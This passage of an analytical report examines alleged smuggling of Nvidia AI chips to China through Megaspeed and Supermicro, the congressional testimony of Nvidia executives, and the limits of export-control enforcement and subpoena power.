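The totals may be too high because they rely on allegations, most of which courts have not ruled on. Dividing by a detection rate of 25 per cent also multiplies any error by four. In the simplified calculation above, counting all 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips as diverted, rather than none, would raise the total by about 355,000 H100-equivalents. The Supermicro indictment explicitly alleges that $510 million of servers reached China, although other passages suggest a larger amount. Counting only the $510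 million would cut the central result from 610,000 to about 365,000.

The largest schemes may also be the easiest to find. If investigators and reporters have already uncovered most of them, the rest would be mostly small deals, and multiplying the known total by four would give too high an estimate. Epoch AI's range allows for this possibility.

The evidence for large-scale smuggling is good because it comes from prosecutors, reporters in several countries and now trade statistics. The figure of 660,000 is much less certain. Epoch AI itself says it cannot choose confidently between detection rates of 10 and 80 per cent from the evidence.

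### Why a national total says little about DeepSeek

Smugglers' customers include many organisations that do not develop leading AI models. The largest order one broker described to The Information was for $120 million of servers containing 2,400 H100s, more chips than DeepSeek reported using to train V3. According to Epoch AI, the buyer was an electrical appliance company. Universities and military units have also sought restricted chips, and some buyers may have rented them out.

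Individual training runs use few chips compared with the national estimates. DePue's estimate of 2,000 to 2,500 Blackwells for V4-Pro equals about 5,000 to 6,250 H100s, which is less than 1 per cent of Epoch AI's central total. The low end of Epoch AI's range, equivalent to 290,000 H100s, would be enough for more than 45 such clusters. The five Chinese training runs that DePue measured would together need 2.5 to 3.5 per cent of the central total.

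A high estimate of the number of smuggled chips shows that DeepSeek could have bought some, but so could hundreds of other organisations. Even a low estimate would not rule out purchases by DeepSeek, because a few thousand chips would have been enough. Dividing the total among developers by their share of the Chinese AI market would not help either, because a developer that rents chips abroad may not have bought any smuggled ones.

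## What more can Congress learn by compelling companies to answer?

From questioning Nvidia, Congress has so far learned more about what the company's managers knew than about where its chips went. In December 2026, two House committees interviewed chief executive Jensen Huang and general counsel Tim Teter under oath. Huang put sales to Megaspeed at a few billion dollars. Teter said Nvidia had seen no warning signs when it took Megaspeed on as a customer, and he could not remember how many servers Nvidia had later failed to account for.

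Both men appeared voluntarily. A subpoena for documents would probably add more than further interviews, because the missing facts are serial numbers, delivery dates and addresses, which few executives could give from memory.

### From a letter to a contempt charge

A committee usually starts with a letter, and can move to stronger measures if that fails:

| Step | What the company or witness must do | Consequence of refusing |
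|---|---|---|
| Letter | Nothing | Bad publicity, and perhaps a subpoena |
| Voluntary interview | Tell the truth, but may decline to answer | Perhaps a subpoena |
| Subpoena | Hand over documents, or attend and answer relevant questions | Contempt proceedings or a lawsuit |
| Criminal contempt | Stand trial, if the Justice Department prosecutes | One to 12 months in jail and a fine |
| Civil lawsuit | Obey the court's order | Penalties set by the court |

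A criminal contempt case begins with a committee's recommendation, which the full House or Senate must approve. The case then goes to the federal prosecutor in Washington, and the Justice Department decides for itself whether to bring charges. Steve Bannon and Peter Navarro, two former advisers to President Trump, each served four months for defying a House subpoena, but the department declined to prosecute two other Trump aides whom the House had cited in the same inquiry.

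A lawsuit is often better for obtaining records, although it can be slow. In October 2015 a Senate subcommittee subpoenaed the head of Backpage, a classified advertising website. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to enforce the subpoena in court, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. House subpoenas also lapse when a Congress ends, so any that committees issue now will expire in January 2027 unless the new House reissues them.

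Lying to a committee is a crime even in a voluntary interview. The federal law on false statements carries up to five years in prison. Perjury carries the same maximum but requires an oath, so the false-statements law is often easier to use for private interviews. In 1949 the Supreme Court overturned a perjury conviction because the jury had not been required to find that enough committee members were present when the witness testified.

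"I do not recall" is a fairly safe answer under either law. To prosecute a witness for saying it, the Justice Department would have to prove that the witness did remember, usually with an email or message sent at the time.

### Who can issue a subpoena?

In the House, a committee can authorise a subpoena by majority vote or give that power to its chair, as most have done. Senate committees set their own rules, and some require either a vote or the consent of the senior minority member. The majority party holds the chair and most of the seats on each committee, so minority members can usually only request information by letter.

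Members of the minority party can win a subpoena vote if enough of the majority join them. In July 2025, three Republicans helped Democrats on a House subcommittee pass a motion to subpoena the Justice Department's files on Jeffrey Epstein. A similar motion about Nvidia might succeed, since members of both parties have criticised the company.

From January, Democrats will need less help to compel companies to answer. At the Senate hearing on 3 December, Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, warned Huang that a change in leadership would bring "a lot more subpoena power", according to Decoding Fox News's edited transcript, *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026).

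### Records that are hard to reach

A committee has little hope of enforcing a subpoena against a foreign company with no staff or property in the United States. DeepSeek and Megaspeed could probably ignore one. China's Data Security Law also forbids companies from giving data stored in China to foreign courts or law enforcement agencies without official approval. That ban may or may not cover congressional committees, but a Chinese company would have good reason to be cautious.

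Congress can reach American companies much more easily than the foreign companies they dealt with. Aivres, which sent Megaspeed's subsidiary $25 million of servers in June 2024, is based in California. Export regulations require companies to keep records of such sales for five years, so Aivres should have the paperwork until 2029. Bain Capital, an American investment firm, owns the operator of Megaspeed's largest known data centre site. A subpoena to Bain might produce the site's lease and electricity bills, though Bain could argue that the records belong to its Asian subsidiary.

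Attorney-client privilege is a weaker obstacle in Congress than in court. The Congressional Research Service, which advises lawmakers, says in its *Congressional Oversight Manual* that committees decide whether to accept a claim of privilege. They often accept it, partly to avoid a dispute. Teter, a lawyer, cited privilege twice when the House committees questioned him. Megaspeed could make the same claim for the census of its chips, because it hired an American law firm to carry it out.

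People can invoke the Fifth Amendment's protection against self-incrimination before Congress, but a company can't use it to withhold business records. A committee can obtain immunity for a witness who invokes the amendment, but this can ruin a later prosecution, so the Justice Department would probably object in the Megaspeed case.

The department also resists sharing files from open investigations, and grand jury evidence is secret by law. Trials and guilty pleas can eventually make more evidence public. In the Supermicro case, one of the three people charged with conspiring to divert servers to China pleaded guilty in October, according to the Reuters story *Nvidia lawyer says Megaspeed raised no 'red flags' during customer review* (AsiaOne, 2026).

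Lawmakers may see classified evidence but cannot publish it. Jensen Huang is due to give the House Intelligence Committee a classified briefing on 10 December about Alice Huang, the former Megaspeed executive, and possible espionage against Nvidia, according to the Associated Press' *Nvidia Agreed to ‘Non Public’ Conditions With China to Get Key Technology* (2026). Even if the committee learns a lot, outsiders may be unable to check its conclusions, as with the unnamed official's claims about DeepSeek.

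### What can Congress get from BIS?

BIS may hold better evidence than Nvidia. The Export Control Reform Act generally keeps licence applications, licensing decisions and evidence from investigations confidential, unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. But the same provision, section 4820(h) of title 50 of the US Code, requires BIS to give this information to a congressional committee "of appropriate jurisdiction" if the committee's chair or senior minority member asks for it.

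This gives Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on House Foreign Affairs, an unusually strong position. He cannot issue a subpoena, but he can request export-control records under the act without Republican support. If BIS refused, he would have no quick way to force it to comply. The Select Committee's position is less certain because it cannot write legislation, and BIS could dispute whether the committee has the right jurisdiction.

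A committee that gets confidential submissions this way must also keep them secret unless the full committee decides that withholding them is "contrary to the national interest", so the public may learn nothing from a successful request.

Licence files would also be of limited use for Megaspeed. If it really was a Singapore company, most of its imports into Malaysia would not have needed a licence, so BIS would have no applications for them to disclose. BIS's reports on the September 2024 and June 2025 inspections would be more useful, especially if they include a count of chips. But they are part of an open investigation, so BIS may be reluctant to share them despite the act.

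### What the committee learned from makers of chip equipment

The Select Committee had more success getting figures in an earlier inquiry, which covered chipmaking equipment. In November 2024 it asked five companies about their Chinese sales: Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research in the United States, ASML in the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron in Japan. In its October 2025 report, *Selling the Forges of the Future*, it calculated that Chinese customers had bought $38 billion of equipment from the five companies in 2024, 66 per cent more than in 2022. Those purchases made up about 39 per cent of the companies' sales.

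The manufacturers' sales figures let the committee measure what Chinese customers had bought, which it has not managed to do for Nvidia's chips. The committee needed little investigative power to get the total, because all five companies publish their revenue from China. Lists of individual customers are harder to get without a company's cooperation.

Chipmaking equipment is also easier to trace than chips. A toolmaker normally sells directly to the factory, and its engineers install the machine and return to service it. Nvidia's sales records often don't show where chips went after a server maker bought them.

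Most of the $38 billion in purchases were legal, so the figure does not measure smuggling. The committee mainly criticised differences between American, Dutch and Japanese rules that let some manufacturers sell what others could not.

### How Nvidia's executives came to testify

The committees threatened Nvidia with a subpoena but did not issue one. They asked Jensen Huang for a briefing on 5 November 2026 and for a transcribed interview a week later, and by 17 November he and Teter had agreed to appear. Nvidia's board reinstated Huang as chief executive on 23 November, about a week before his interview.

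The committees also wanted to ask about Jensen Huang's alleged affair with Alice Huang, whom some US officials accuse of links to Chinese intelligence. China denies the accusation. Sharpe Research's *Nvidia's top lawyer* (2026), an analysis by a little-known research site, says Singapore's authorities gave her a stern warning over possibly inaccurate declarations but found insufficient evidence of an offence. It adds that Singapore did not investigate her for espionage and that nobody has reported any charge against her.

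The affair is relevant to the chip inquiry because it might explain why Nvidia trusted Megaspeed or was slow to question it. But if Huang's dates are right, it cannot explain why Nvidia accepted the company. He told the Senate that they met at the end of 2023, at a dinner for new cloud customers. ABC News' *Nvidia agreed to ‘non public’ conditions with China to get key technology* (2026), another Associated Press story, reported that he told the House the affair began in the second half of 2024. Nvidia made Megaspeed an official partner in November 2023, and the large purchases began in June 2024.

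### What Huang remembered about Megaspeed

Over 253 pages of testimony, Huang gave the answer "I don't know" 122 times and "I do not recall" 138 times, or about one such answer per page, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairmen Mast and Moolenaar Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026). The count is a poor measure of how much he withheld about chips, because he also gave these answers to questions about his security clearance and private life. Only four of the 13 highlights in the release concern Megaspeed's business, smuggling or the use of Nvidia's chips to train Chinese models.

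According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From Jensen Huang's Transcribed Interview* (2026), Huang did not know or recall how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, whether Megaspeed had subsidiaries, what checks Nvidia had made or why Nvidia had stopped selling to it. A chief executive might well not know how many chips one customer bought, but it is more surprising that he could not explain why Nvidia had cut off its largest buyer in Southeast Asia, especially after Nvidia had spent a year answering questions about Megaspeed.

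The committee also listed Nvidia's revenue from Megaspeed among the things Huang did not know. But he gave a rough figure in the interview, "a few billion dollars" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Jensen Huang transcript shows ‘a willful blindness’, House chairs say*). This fits the customs records, which show at least $4.6 billion of imports. The two figures should not match exactly, because the declared value of a server also includes other companies' parts and the server maker's profit.

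On smuggling in general, he retreated from his 2025 statement that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". Under oath, he said he had seen reports of smuggling and did not deny them. He told the House that a chip passes through so many companies that there are "too many points of leakages", Ruwitch reported. But he added that Nvidia's visits to Megaspeed had found nothing to support the claims of smuggling.

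His written testimony to the Senate, the *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), is more carefully worded. He wrote that he believes Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them or would divert them. This would be true even if a customer diverted thousands of chips, as long as Nvidia did not suspect it at the time of the sale. He also wrote that he "did not believe" Megaspeed was diverting chips, and promised that Nvidia would keep investigating and cooperate with the government.

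### What Teter said about customer checks and missing chips

Teter's interview was more informative, although its transcript is shorter, at 183 pages. He said Nvidia's 2023 review of Megaspeed "did not find any red flags". According to AsiaOne, he told the committees that neither Megaspeed's lack of revenue nor its ownership structure had caused concern.

That suggests a weak review. Megaspeed's small cash balance and its sale to a shell company four days before Nvidia made it a partner were good reasons to ask who would pay for the chips and who would use them, though they are not evidence of smuggling.

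Nvidia did little to check where its chips went after a sale. Teter said the company began post-shipment checks in 2025, shortly before the New York Times published its investigation of Megaspeed that October. By then Megaspeed had been buying chips in bulk for more than a year. Teter compared the chips to Dell laptops and Toyota trucks, which their makers also cannot locate after a sale.

The comparison accurately describes the hardware, but a laptop buyer doesn't normally need a licence, and few customers buy billions of dollars' worth. Nvidia could have asked a customer of that size for a list of serial numbers and sites, even without tracking devices in the chips.

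Teter could not remember how many servers were unaccounted for after the checks, though ABC News reports that he was "very pleased" with the results at the time. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Top Five Takeaways From NVIDIA General Counsel Tim Teter's Transcribed Interview* (2026), he also indicated that in 2025 he might not have seen a failure to locate up to 50 Blackwell chips as a sign of smuggling. Fifty chips would fill about six servers and cost $1.7 million at the average price of Megaspeed's imports. The gap between Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count is much larger, at about 50,000 chips.

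Asked whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China, Teter replied, "I don't think I know that even today." He also said nobody had raised a concern about diversion. This is hard to reconcile with the Times' report that US officials had told Nvidia about their concerns, though he may have meant nobody had raised it with him personally. Nvidia's records of its contacts with those officials could show whether they raised concerns about diversion, and with whom.

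### Why and when did Nvidia cut Megaspeed off?

Teter said he decided to block sales to Megaspeed after Nvidia could not complete a check in Malaysia. News agencies disagree about what he said went wrong. AsiaOne reports that Megaspeed refused to let Nvidia into its facilities, while ABC News reports that Malaysia's government blocked the visit. Sharpe Research says Nvidia's staff were told they could not open crates.

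It matters whether Megaspeed or a government kept Nvidia out. A refusal by Megaspeed would be suspicious, whereas a government might keep out a foreign company for reasons unrelated to the chips. Huang testified to the Senate that Megaspeed would not let Nvidia look inside some boxes, though he said he had learned the reason only that week.

The date of the block is also disputed. The Commerce and Justice departments date it to June 2025, but Teter said he was "certain" that it was in October and unsure about anything earlier. Customs data show 17,544 of Nvidia's GB300 chips reaching Megaspeed that November. If Nvidia imposed the block in October, a server maker could have bought those chips in an ordinary purchase in September. If Nvidia imposed it in June, the server maker would have had to keep the chips for about five months or buy them after the block.

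Teter also indicated that Nvidia might not have told server makers about a sales block, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. The committee's wording leaves it unclear whether he meant the 2025 block or a wider one in November 2026. If he meant the earlier one, the server maker may have gone ahead with the November delivery simply because it did not know it was supposed to stop.

Huang and Teter gave different accounts of what Huang knew:

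| Date | Witness | Account of the block |
|---|---|---|
| 1 December, House | Huang | First said nobody had brought it to his attention, then that he had learned of it at some point; did not know the reason |
| 2 December, House | Teter | Told Huang "right away", and Huang accepted it |
| 3 December, Senate | Huang | Heard of it from Teter but did not recall when; learned the reason after his House interview |

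These accounts come from Sharpe Research, which notes that Teter never explicitly said he had given Huang the reason. Both men could therefore be telling the truth, but it seems unlikely that a chief executive would hear that Nvidia was cutting off so large a customer and not ask why.

### How accurate were the committees' summaries?

The committees published accounts on the evenings of the interviews, three days before they released Huang's transcript and five days before they released Teter's. Sharpe Research compared 32 statements by lawmakers about Teter's interview with the full text. It judged 12 to be confirmed and 14 to be right in part or in substance but not as worded. Three were not in the transcript, although some exchanges were off the record, and three could not be checked. The transcript flatly contradicted none of them. These are one site's judgements, but they suggest that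 the accounts are reasonably reliable about the topics discussed but should not be relied on for exact claims.

The case of Mellanox, an Israeli networking company that Nvidia bought in 2020, shows how the public account of an interview could differ from the transcript. Moolenaar said Teter had revealed a "secret agreement with the Chinese Communist Party" to keep critical technology out of the United States, according to the House Select Committee on the CCP. In the transcript, Teter described conditions that Nvidia had accepted from Chinese competition regulators, including keeping Mellanox's engineering work in Israel. He said Nvidia already planned to do so, and he objected to the word "confidential", preferring "non-public". The agreement existed, but Moolenaar made it sound much more sinister than Teter did, and it has no direct bearing on whether anyone smuggled chips.

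Moolenaar's view of the witness changed too. On 2 December he said Teter had been "unable to give straight answers" about export controls. Five days later he and Brian Mast, the Foreign Affairs chairman, thanked Teter for his "candor", according to the House Select Committee on China. They still saw "real questions" about whether Nvidia had maintained basic systems for complying with export controls.

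On responsibility for compliance, the transcript seems to justify the lawmakers' criticism. Huang told the House that Teter was ultimately responsible for compliance. Teter said he oversaw the trade-compliance team but called compliance a "companywide effort", and when Meeks suggested that no single person had been in charge, he replied, "I think that's right."

### Which links in the chain of proof are stronger now?

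The evidence of sales is stronger. Until December, estimates of Megaspeed's purchases came mostly from customs data and press reports. Nvidia's chief executive has now given a broadly similar figure under oath, but he did not break it down by chip model or date. Investigators would need those details to work out which sales required a licence.

Congress also knows more about what Nvidia knew, which helps determine whether anyone deliberately broke the law. Teter's testimony mostly describes a company that did not look very hard. That makes deliberate smuggling by Nvidia less likely, but it is not a complete defence. Under the export regulations, a company can be treated as knowing something if it consciously disregarded the facts or deliberately avoided learning them. To prove either, an investigator would need to show that Nvidia's staff had seen specific warnings and chosen not to follow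 them up. The House chairmen made a similar accusation when they said Huang showed "willful blindness" to his role in national security, but they did not accuse him of a crime.

Huang testified that he routinely deletes his messages, which would otherwise be the obvious place to look. Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, said at the hearing that he would demand that Nvidia preserve all documents and correspondence on the subject, according to Hendrix. That may protect other employees' messages and any copies on the company's systems, but it cannot recover what Huang has already deleted unless the people he wrote to kept their copies.

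The evidence about where the chips went has barely improved. If Megaspeed did refuse to open its crates, that is suspicious, but it doesn't show that the chips left Malaysia. Neither witness identified a chip that reached China, a Chinese developer that received one or a model trained on it. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, Huang did not know whether Nvidia was helping Chinese developers train models on Blackwells. The committee's summaries of the two interviews contain nothing new about how DeepSeek got its chips.

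Nvidia's inspection records would be the best records to subpoena next. They should list which Megaspeed sites its staff visited, when, and how many chips of each model they found. If the records include serial numbers, investigators could compare them with the server makers' sales records and identify delivered chips that Nvidia's staff did not record. The committees have instead discussed subpoenas for members of Nvidia's board, according to the Associated Press. Directors could explain how Huang got his job back, but they are unlikely to know the contents of individual crates in Malaysia.

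## Have the inquiries changed export enforcement?

None of the main chip-smuggling prosecutions appears to have started with a congressional inquiry. BIS opened its Megaspeed case in 2024, before the committees took an interest, and was already intercepting smuggled chips in early 2025. The inquiries may have sped up some decisions in late 2026, especially BIS's blacklisting of Megaspeed. They have also revealed much about how the Commerce Department deals with Nvidia.

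On 8 December 2026 the Justice Department publicly accused three men of diverting servers to China on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers. This is the most direct accusation so far that Megaspeed was involved in diversion, but no court has ruled on it.

### Which came first?

An inquiry cannot have caused something that happened before it. Dates alone rule out several claims that Congress might make for itself:

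| Government action | Related step in Congress | Could Congress have caused it? |
|---|---|---|
| BIS opens its Megaspeed investigation, 2024 | Senator Cotton's letter, 13 October 2025 | No |
| BIS stops a shipment of chips in Atlanta, February 2025 | The Select Committee's questions to Nvidia, 16 April 2025 | No |
| The H20 needs a licence, 9 April 2025 | The DeepSeek report, 16 April 2025 | Not through the report |
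| BIS inspects Megaspeed and interviews Alice Huang, June 2025 | Senator Cotton's letter, 13 October 2025 | No |
| BIS eases its policy on the H200, 15 January 2026 | Moolenaar's letter, 28 January 2026 | No |
| First Supermicro indictment, 19 March 2026 | The Select Committee's questions to Nvidia, 16 April 2025 | Possibly, but there is no evidence of a link |
| BIS puts Megaspeed on the Entity List, November 2026 | The House chairmen's letter, 5 November 2026 | Possibly |
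| New indictment linked to Megaspeed, 8 December 2026 | Interviews and a Senate hearing, 1 to 3 December 2026 | It could have affected the timing |

The Select Committee's DeepSeek report came out too late to have prompted the restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip. Gizmodo's *U.S. House Panel Says China’s DeepSeek AI Is a ‘Profound Threat’* noted that the report came out a day after the new restriction, and the government had told Nvidia about the licence requirement a week before. The committee may have had some influence earlier, because Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had urged the White House in January 2025 to consider restricting the H20. But in July the administration agreed to license H20 sales again, over Moolenaar's objections.

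Senator Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, asked Commerce to investigate Megaspeed's ownership and its ties to American chip companies when US officials were already looking into the company. His letter to Lutnick, released by Senator Cotton's office (2025), relied on a New York Times article from four days earlier that had reported the officials' inquiry. Before he wrote, BIS had also asked Nvidia for its sales records and interviewed Alice Huang.

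Moolenaar's January 2026 letter about DeepSeek and the H200 rule seems to have had little effect. He sent it 13 days after the new policy began, and BIS later licensed H200 sales to more Chinese buyers. It is unclear whether Commerce replied or issued the guidance he requested. Officials were working on new guidance in June 2026, but it dealt with a different problem, Chinese companies buying Blackwells through foreign subsidiaries.

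Of the enforcement actions, the blacklisting of Megaspeed is the most likely to have resulted from the inquiries. BIS had checked the company twice by June 2025 but did not add it to the Entity List until November 2026. The listing probably came after 16 November, because the Commerce and Justice departments did not mention it in their joint statement that day, which presented their record as favorably as possible. By then the House chairmen had written to Jensen Huang, and the story involving him was widely reported. Congress and the press were applying pressure at the same time, so the dates don't show how much either contributed to the listing.

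The remote-access rule also came soon after the chairmen's first letter, taking effect two weeks later. But BIS had probably been preparing such a detailed rule for longer than that.

The inquiries could have affected cases that are still secret, and comparing dates would not show this. David Rybicki, a lawyer who defends companies in export cases, told Gerut that most investigations take years. If an inquiry in 2025 gave BIS a useful lead, the public might not hear of the resulting case until 2028.

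### The Supermicro case and its link to Megaspeed

The biggest prosecution concerns servers worth about $2.5 billion. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York charged Supermicro co-founder Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, sales manager Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang and contractor Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun with conspiring to divert American-assembled servers to China, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

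On 8 December prosecutors unsealed a superseding indictment, which replaces an earlier one and adds Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman, as a defendant. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged In Superseding Indictment With Conspiring To Divert U.S. Technology* (2026) alleges that the defendants diverted U.S. technology "including on behalf of Megaspeed and its customers".

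Prosecutors say Shao paid for servers for Megaspeed and its customers and coordinated their shipment to China, according to a Reuters story in The Straits Times, *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026). They accuse Shao, Liaw and Chang of conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods and defraud the United States. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Shao and Chang are fugitives. Sun pleaded guilty in October.

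The most specific allegation about Megaspeed concerns an order in spring 2025. Farrell (2026), in *DOJ links Megaspeed to multibillion-dollar Nvidia-chip smuggling scheme*, quotes an April 2025 message in which Liaw allegedly thanked Shao for "bringing big business". Prosecutors allege that Liaw then told a broker to buy more than 1,000 servers, some containing Blackwell chips, through a front company in Japan and ship them to Megaspeed.

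If each server held eight chips, the order came to at least 8,000 chips, worth about $270 million at the average price of Megaspeed's imports. That equals about a sixth of the 50,000-chip gap between Megaspeed's imports and Nvidia's count, but the order might not explain any of the gap. The servers might be among those Nvidia found, or they might never have appeared in the customs data that reporters searched.

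The new link also suggests that Epoch AI's estimate of total smuggling may count some servers twice. The estimate treats the Supermicro case and the Megaspeed gap as separate diversions, but Megaspeed's recorded imports may have included some of the Supermicro servers.

Prosecutors have not charged Megaspeed, Supermicro or Alice Huang, but the indictment refers to a Megaspeed "Owner-1", whom a source identified to Reuters as Huang. According to Farrell, prosecutors allege that Owner-1 stepped down as managing director in November 2023 but kept a leading role and continued to work with Shao. If they can prove this, Megaspeed's change of ownership that month changed less about who ran the company than its registrations suggested. It would not by itself prove that a Chinese company controlled Megaspeed.

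Megaspeed did not immediately respond to the indictment, but said in November that its business was "legitimate and lawful". Supermicro blamed "three rogue individuals" and said it had blocked Megaspeed starting in February 2025. If that is true, the alleged order came two months later, which would explain why the defendants needed a front company.

Nvidia said it was cooperating with the government. Jensen Huang had told Congress a week earlier that he had seen no evidence of diversion by Megaspeed. The indictment challenges Nvidia's conclusion about its customer, but Huang may have honestly described what he knew.

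### Which end users do prosecutors name?

Prosecutors have said more about the alleged smugglers than about who used the chips. The US attorney in Manhattan, Jamie McDonald, said Megaspeed's customers included some "with ties to the Chinese military", according to an AFP story in The Korea Times, *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026). News accounts of the indictment do not name those customers or identify DeepSeek or any other AI developer as a recipient.

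The Justice Department also says that one of Shao's companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems. If true, this makes the case more serious, but it is not an allegation that the company used the servers. Shao could still have been buying chips for a commercial cloud.

Prosecutors in Texas say a smuggling ring exported or tried to export about 7,000 Nvidia chips worth at least $160 million. According to The Wire China, court documents identify one buyer as Fortune Global, a Hong Kong logistics company. Reporters used a website registration and a supplier's filings to connect Fortune Global to Shengda, a Shenzhen logistics company that specialises in data centres. Shengda did not respond to The Wire China's request for comment. Because both firms are logistics companies, the end user may be someone else.

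There are at least three other recent cases. The largest involves more than $300 million of servers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026).

| Case | What prosecutors allege | Position when last reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supermicro | Diversion of $2.5 billion of servers, partly for Megaspeed | One guilty plea, one defendant awaiting trial, two fugitives | The Straits Times |
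| California | Smuggling of more than $300 million of servers | Owner of a technology company arrested on 1 October 2026 | U.S. Department of Justice |
| Texas | Export or attempted export of about 7,000 H100s and H200s | One guilty plea; two men have pleaded not guilty | The Wire China |
| New York and Atlanta | Two attempts to order servers, one of them for $170 million; both failed | Three arrests in March 2026 | Gerut |
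| Florida | Shipment of 400 A100s; authorities stopped two further attempts | Government seeking to keep 50 seized H200s | Gerut |

The dollar totals include chips that never reached China. Both orders in the New York and Atlanta case fell through, one because of a supplier's compliance checks. BIS agents also seized many of the Texas chips.

### What prosecutors could get that committees could not

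Private messages are central to several of these cases because, unlike customs records, they can show that people knew what they were doing. In the New York and Atlanta case, one defendant allegedly told another not to mention China because it would "draw attention from US government", Gerut reported.

Prosecutors can ask a judge for a warrant to search a phone or an email account before the owner knows about the investigation. A congressional subpoena goes to the person who holds the documents, so that person learns what the committee wants. The difference matters when witnesses delete messages, as Jensen Huang says he routinely does.

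Criminal investigators can also watch a crime as it happens. In the Texas case, agents received a tip in May 2025 about chips in a New Jersey warehouse. BIS sent an undercover agent and removed the chips, according to The Wire China. The alleged smugglers, who thought thieves had taken the chips, offered a $1 million ransom. BIS agents then used surveillance cameras to watch a team inspect the goods, and moved in when trucks came to collect them.

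By the end of the operation, investigators had the chips, the messages and a payment, and people had come to claim the goods. All of this came from a tip and the investigators' own work. BIS had intercepted an earlier shipment in Atlanta two months before the Select Committee started its DeepSeek inquiry.

Prosecutors very likely did not learn the main facts from the hearings. Attorney General Todd Blanche said the investigation behind the December indictment had been running for more than a year. According to Farrell, Sun signed his plea agreement in September 2026, two months before the House chairmen asked to interview Nvidia's executives. A guilty plea can give prosecutors further evidence, since the defendant may agree to testify against the others.

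Warrants also have limits. American agents cannot reach two of the four Supermicro defendants or search a data centre in China. Inspectors can also be fooled. The December indictment alleges that members of the conspiracy shipped the real servers to China and then deceived US inspectors about which equipment was still present. If this is true, a visit by BIS or Nvidia is weaker evidence than it seems unless the inspectors check serial numbers and test the machines.

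### Did Nvidia try to influence the Megaspeed case?

Teter's interview gave Congress its best evidence of contact between Nvidia and the officials investigating Megaspeed. According to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, he learned by email in 2025 that Jensen Huang and two other Nvidia executives had met Alice Huang and a Megaspeed lawyer and discussed the Singapore government's investigation of her. Teter understood that his colleagues wanted him to "find out what's going on".

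He spoke to the lawyer and Alice Huang, probably within days. He then raised what he called a "strange issue" with Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary who runs BIS, and Kessler sent him to the relevant enforcement officials. When Teter asked them about the case, they told him it would be "highly unusual" to share information about an ongoing investigation.

According to this account, the enforcement officials behaved properly and Nvidia learned nothing from them. Nvidia also had a legitimate reason to call BIS. BIS had asked for Nvidia's Megaspeed sales records in May 2025, and a company that receives such a request will want to know whether it should stop selling to the customer.

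The order of events looks worse. Teter made his enquiries after meeting the person under investigation and her company's lawyer, and he reached the enforcement officials through the head of the agency. When asked whether Jensen Huang had wanted him to approach the government as a favour to Alice Huang, he said one "must consider the possibility". He was admitting doubts about Jensen Huang's motives, but his answer is not evidence that anyone in government changed the course of the case.

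Meeks and Kamlager-Dove asked Lutnick for documents on whether Nvidia influenced the investigation or received information about it, and whether Kessler authorised Teter's contact with the investigators, according to EconoTimes. They also asked why Commerce had reportedly paused its own inquiry.

Commerce paused its inquiry because the Justice Department asked it to, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Commerce Pauses Megaspeed Inquiry After Justice Department Request* (2026). Prosecutors often want a civil agency to stand aside so that it doesn't question their witnesses or alert their suspects. The December indictment supports this explanation because it suggests that the criminal case was active.

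Singapore's police warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning to the country, although they found no offence. Investigations there continue, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026).

### Chinese companies' edits to the H200 conditions

Teter also described how BIS consulted Chinese companies about the rules that would bind them. Around early 2026, Kessler sent him proposed national security conditions for selling H200s to China. Teter passed them to Alibaba and ByteDance, and perhaps to Tencent and Baidu, and the companies sent back edits. The House Foreign Affairs Committee reported that he combined the edits into a single position and, at Kessler's request, presented it on a call with officials from several US agencies.

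The committee put this under a heading saying that "Chinese Military Companies Helped Write" the conditions. That goes further than its own summary, where it says the companies proposed changes but not which ones, if any, BIS accepted. The dates are also too vague to show whether Teter circulated a draft of the new H200 policy, which BIS published in mid-January, or a later set of conditions for individual licences. Investigators could find out which changes BIS accepted, if any, by comparing the first draft, the companies' edits and the final text.

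There is a reasonable case for asking customers whether they can meet a licence condition, because if BIS requires records that no Chinese cloud company keeps, nobody will be able to use the licences. US agencies regularly invite comments on draft rules, including from companies that dislike them.

The consultation on the conditions for H200 sales was private and went through Nvidia, which stood to earn billions from those sales. Comments on a draft rule are normally public, so other people can see what each company wanted and argue against it. The conditions were supposed to keep the chips away from the Chinese military, and the buyers had an obvious interest in weaker checks.

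According to the committee, Chinese companies also asked Nvidia to use two reported front companies, Maginfra and New Matrix, as intermediaries for H200 sales. When lawmakers raised reports that the two might be fronts for smuggling, Teter questioned whether preventing diversion inside China mattered. It matters under the January policy, which requires exporters to confirm that the chips are not for a military user. If a licensed cloud company passes a chip to a military institute, the chip has reached a forbidden user without leaving China.

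This is probably the most valuable information from the December interviews. Prosecutors had no obvious reason to publish it, since consulting customers is not a crime, and BIS and Nvidia had no motive to.

### Complaints from inside Commerce

Former officials have made the broader accusation that Commerce's leaders held up chip-smuggling cases. CBS News' *Lutnick, deputies impeded probes into Nvidia chip smuggling, insiders say* (2026) reported that dozens of investigations into alleged transfers of Nvidia chips to China almost stopped in 2025, according to a passage quoted in Political Wire's *Lutnick and Aides Impeded Probes Into Chip Smuggling* (2026). One former official said, "Cases died inside Commerce." Investigators became so frustrated that they began passing cases to the FBI.

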